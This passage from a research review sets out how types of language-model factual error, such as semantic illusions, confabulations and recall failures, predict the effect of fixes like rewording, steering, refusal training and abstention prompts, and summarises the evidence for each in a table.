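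Wording can therefore make little difference on average and still determine the answer to particular questions. Rewording is of limited use as a fix because no single style is reliably better, so a user would have to try several and choose among the answers. A majority vote will often pick a wrong answer when only four or five rewordings in 30 give the right one. Kim and colleagues could identify the right answer because they had the answer key, but users without one can correct a semantic illusion only if they have another way to recognise the right answer.

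### What each distinction predicts

The results below come from different models and questions, so they don't show which fixes work better than others. They do show how well each distinction between types of error has predicted the effect of a fix that wasn't used to define it.

| Distinction | Test | Fix predicted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated or associated error (Cheang and colleagues) | Block attention to the subject and see how much the output changes | Refusal training for unassociated errors; outside checking for associated ones | Moderate for refusal: 82% of unassociated errors refused after training on them, 33% of associated errors after training on those, in one small model. Outside checking not tested by type |
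| HK+ or HK- error (*HACK*) | Ask the plain question six times, then change the surrounding prompt | Steering or a plainer prompt for HK+; new facts or abstention for HK- | Moderate on TriviaQA: steering corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK-. Weaker on Natural Questions |
| Recall or encoding failure (Calderon and colleagues) | Compare completion of the source passage with four questions that omit it | Thinking for recall failures; more training text or a larger model for encoding failures | Good that thinking recovers encoded facts more often (64% against 17% in GPT-5), though the definitions widen the gap. Training remedy not tested fact by fact |
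| Semantic illusion or confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | Reword the question and vary the instructions and settings | Changes to prompts or token selection for semantic illusions; outside knowledge for confabulations | Moderate for the first: 29.5% of detected semantic illusions corrected, against 3.9% of confabulations. Weak for the second: about 20% corrected |
| Confabulation or expressed uncertainty (Kim and colleagues) | Add an instruction that permits "I don't know" | An invitation to abstain | Strong that the instruction draws out doubt: confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors. Effect on correct answers not measured |
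| Some sampled answers right, or none (Gao and colleagues) | Sample several replies during training | Reward answers in the first case and abstentions in the second | Good for the overall balance of right and wrong answers in two small models. No results by type of error |
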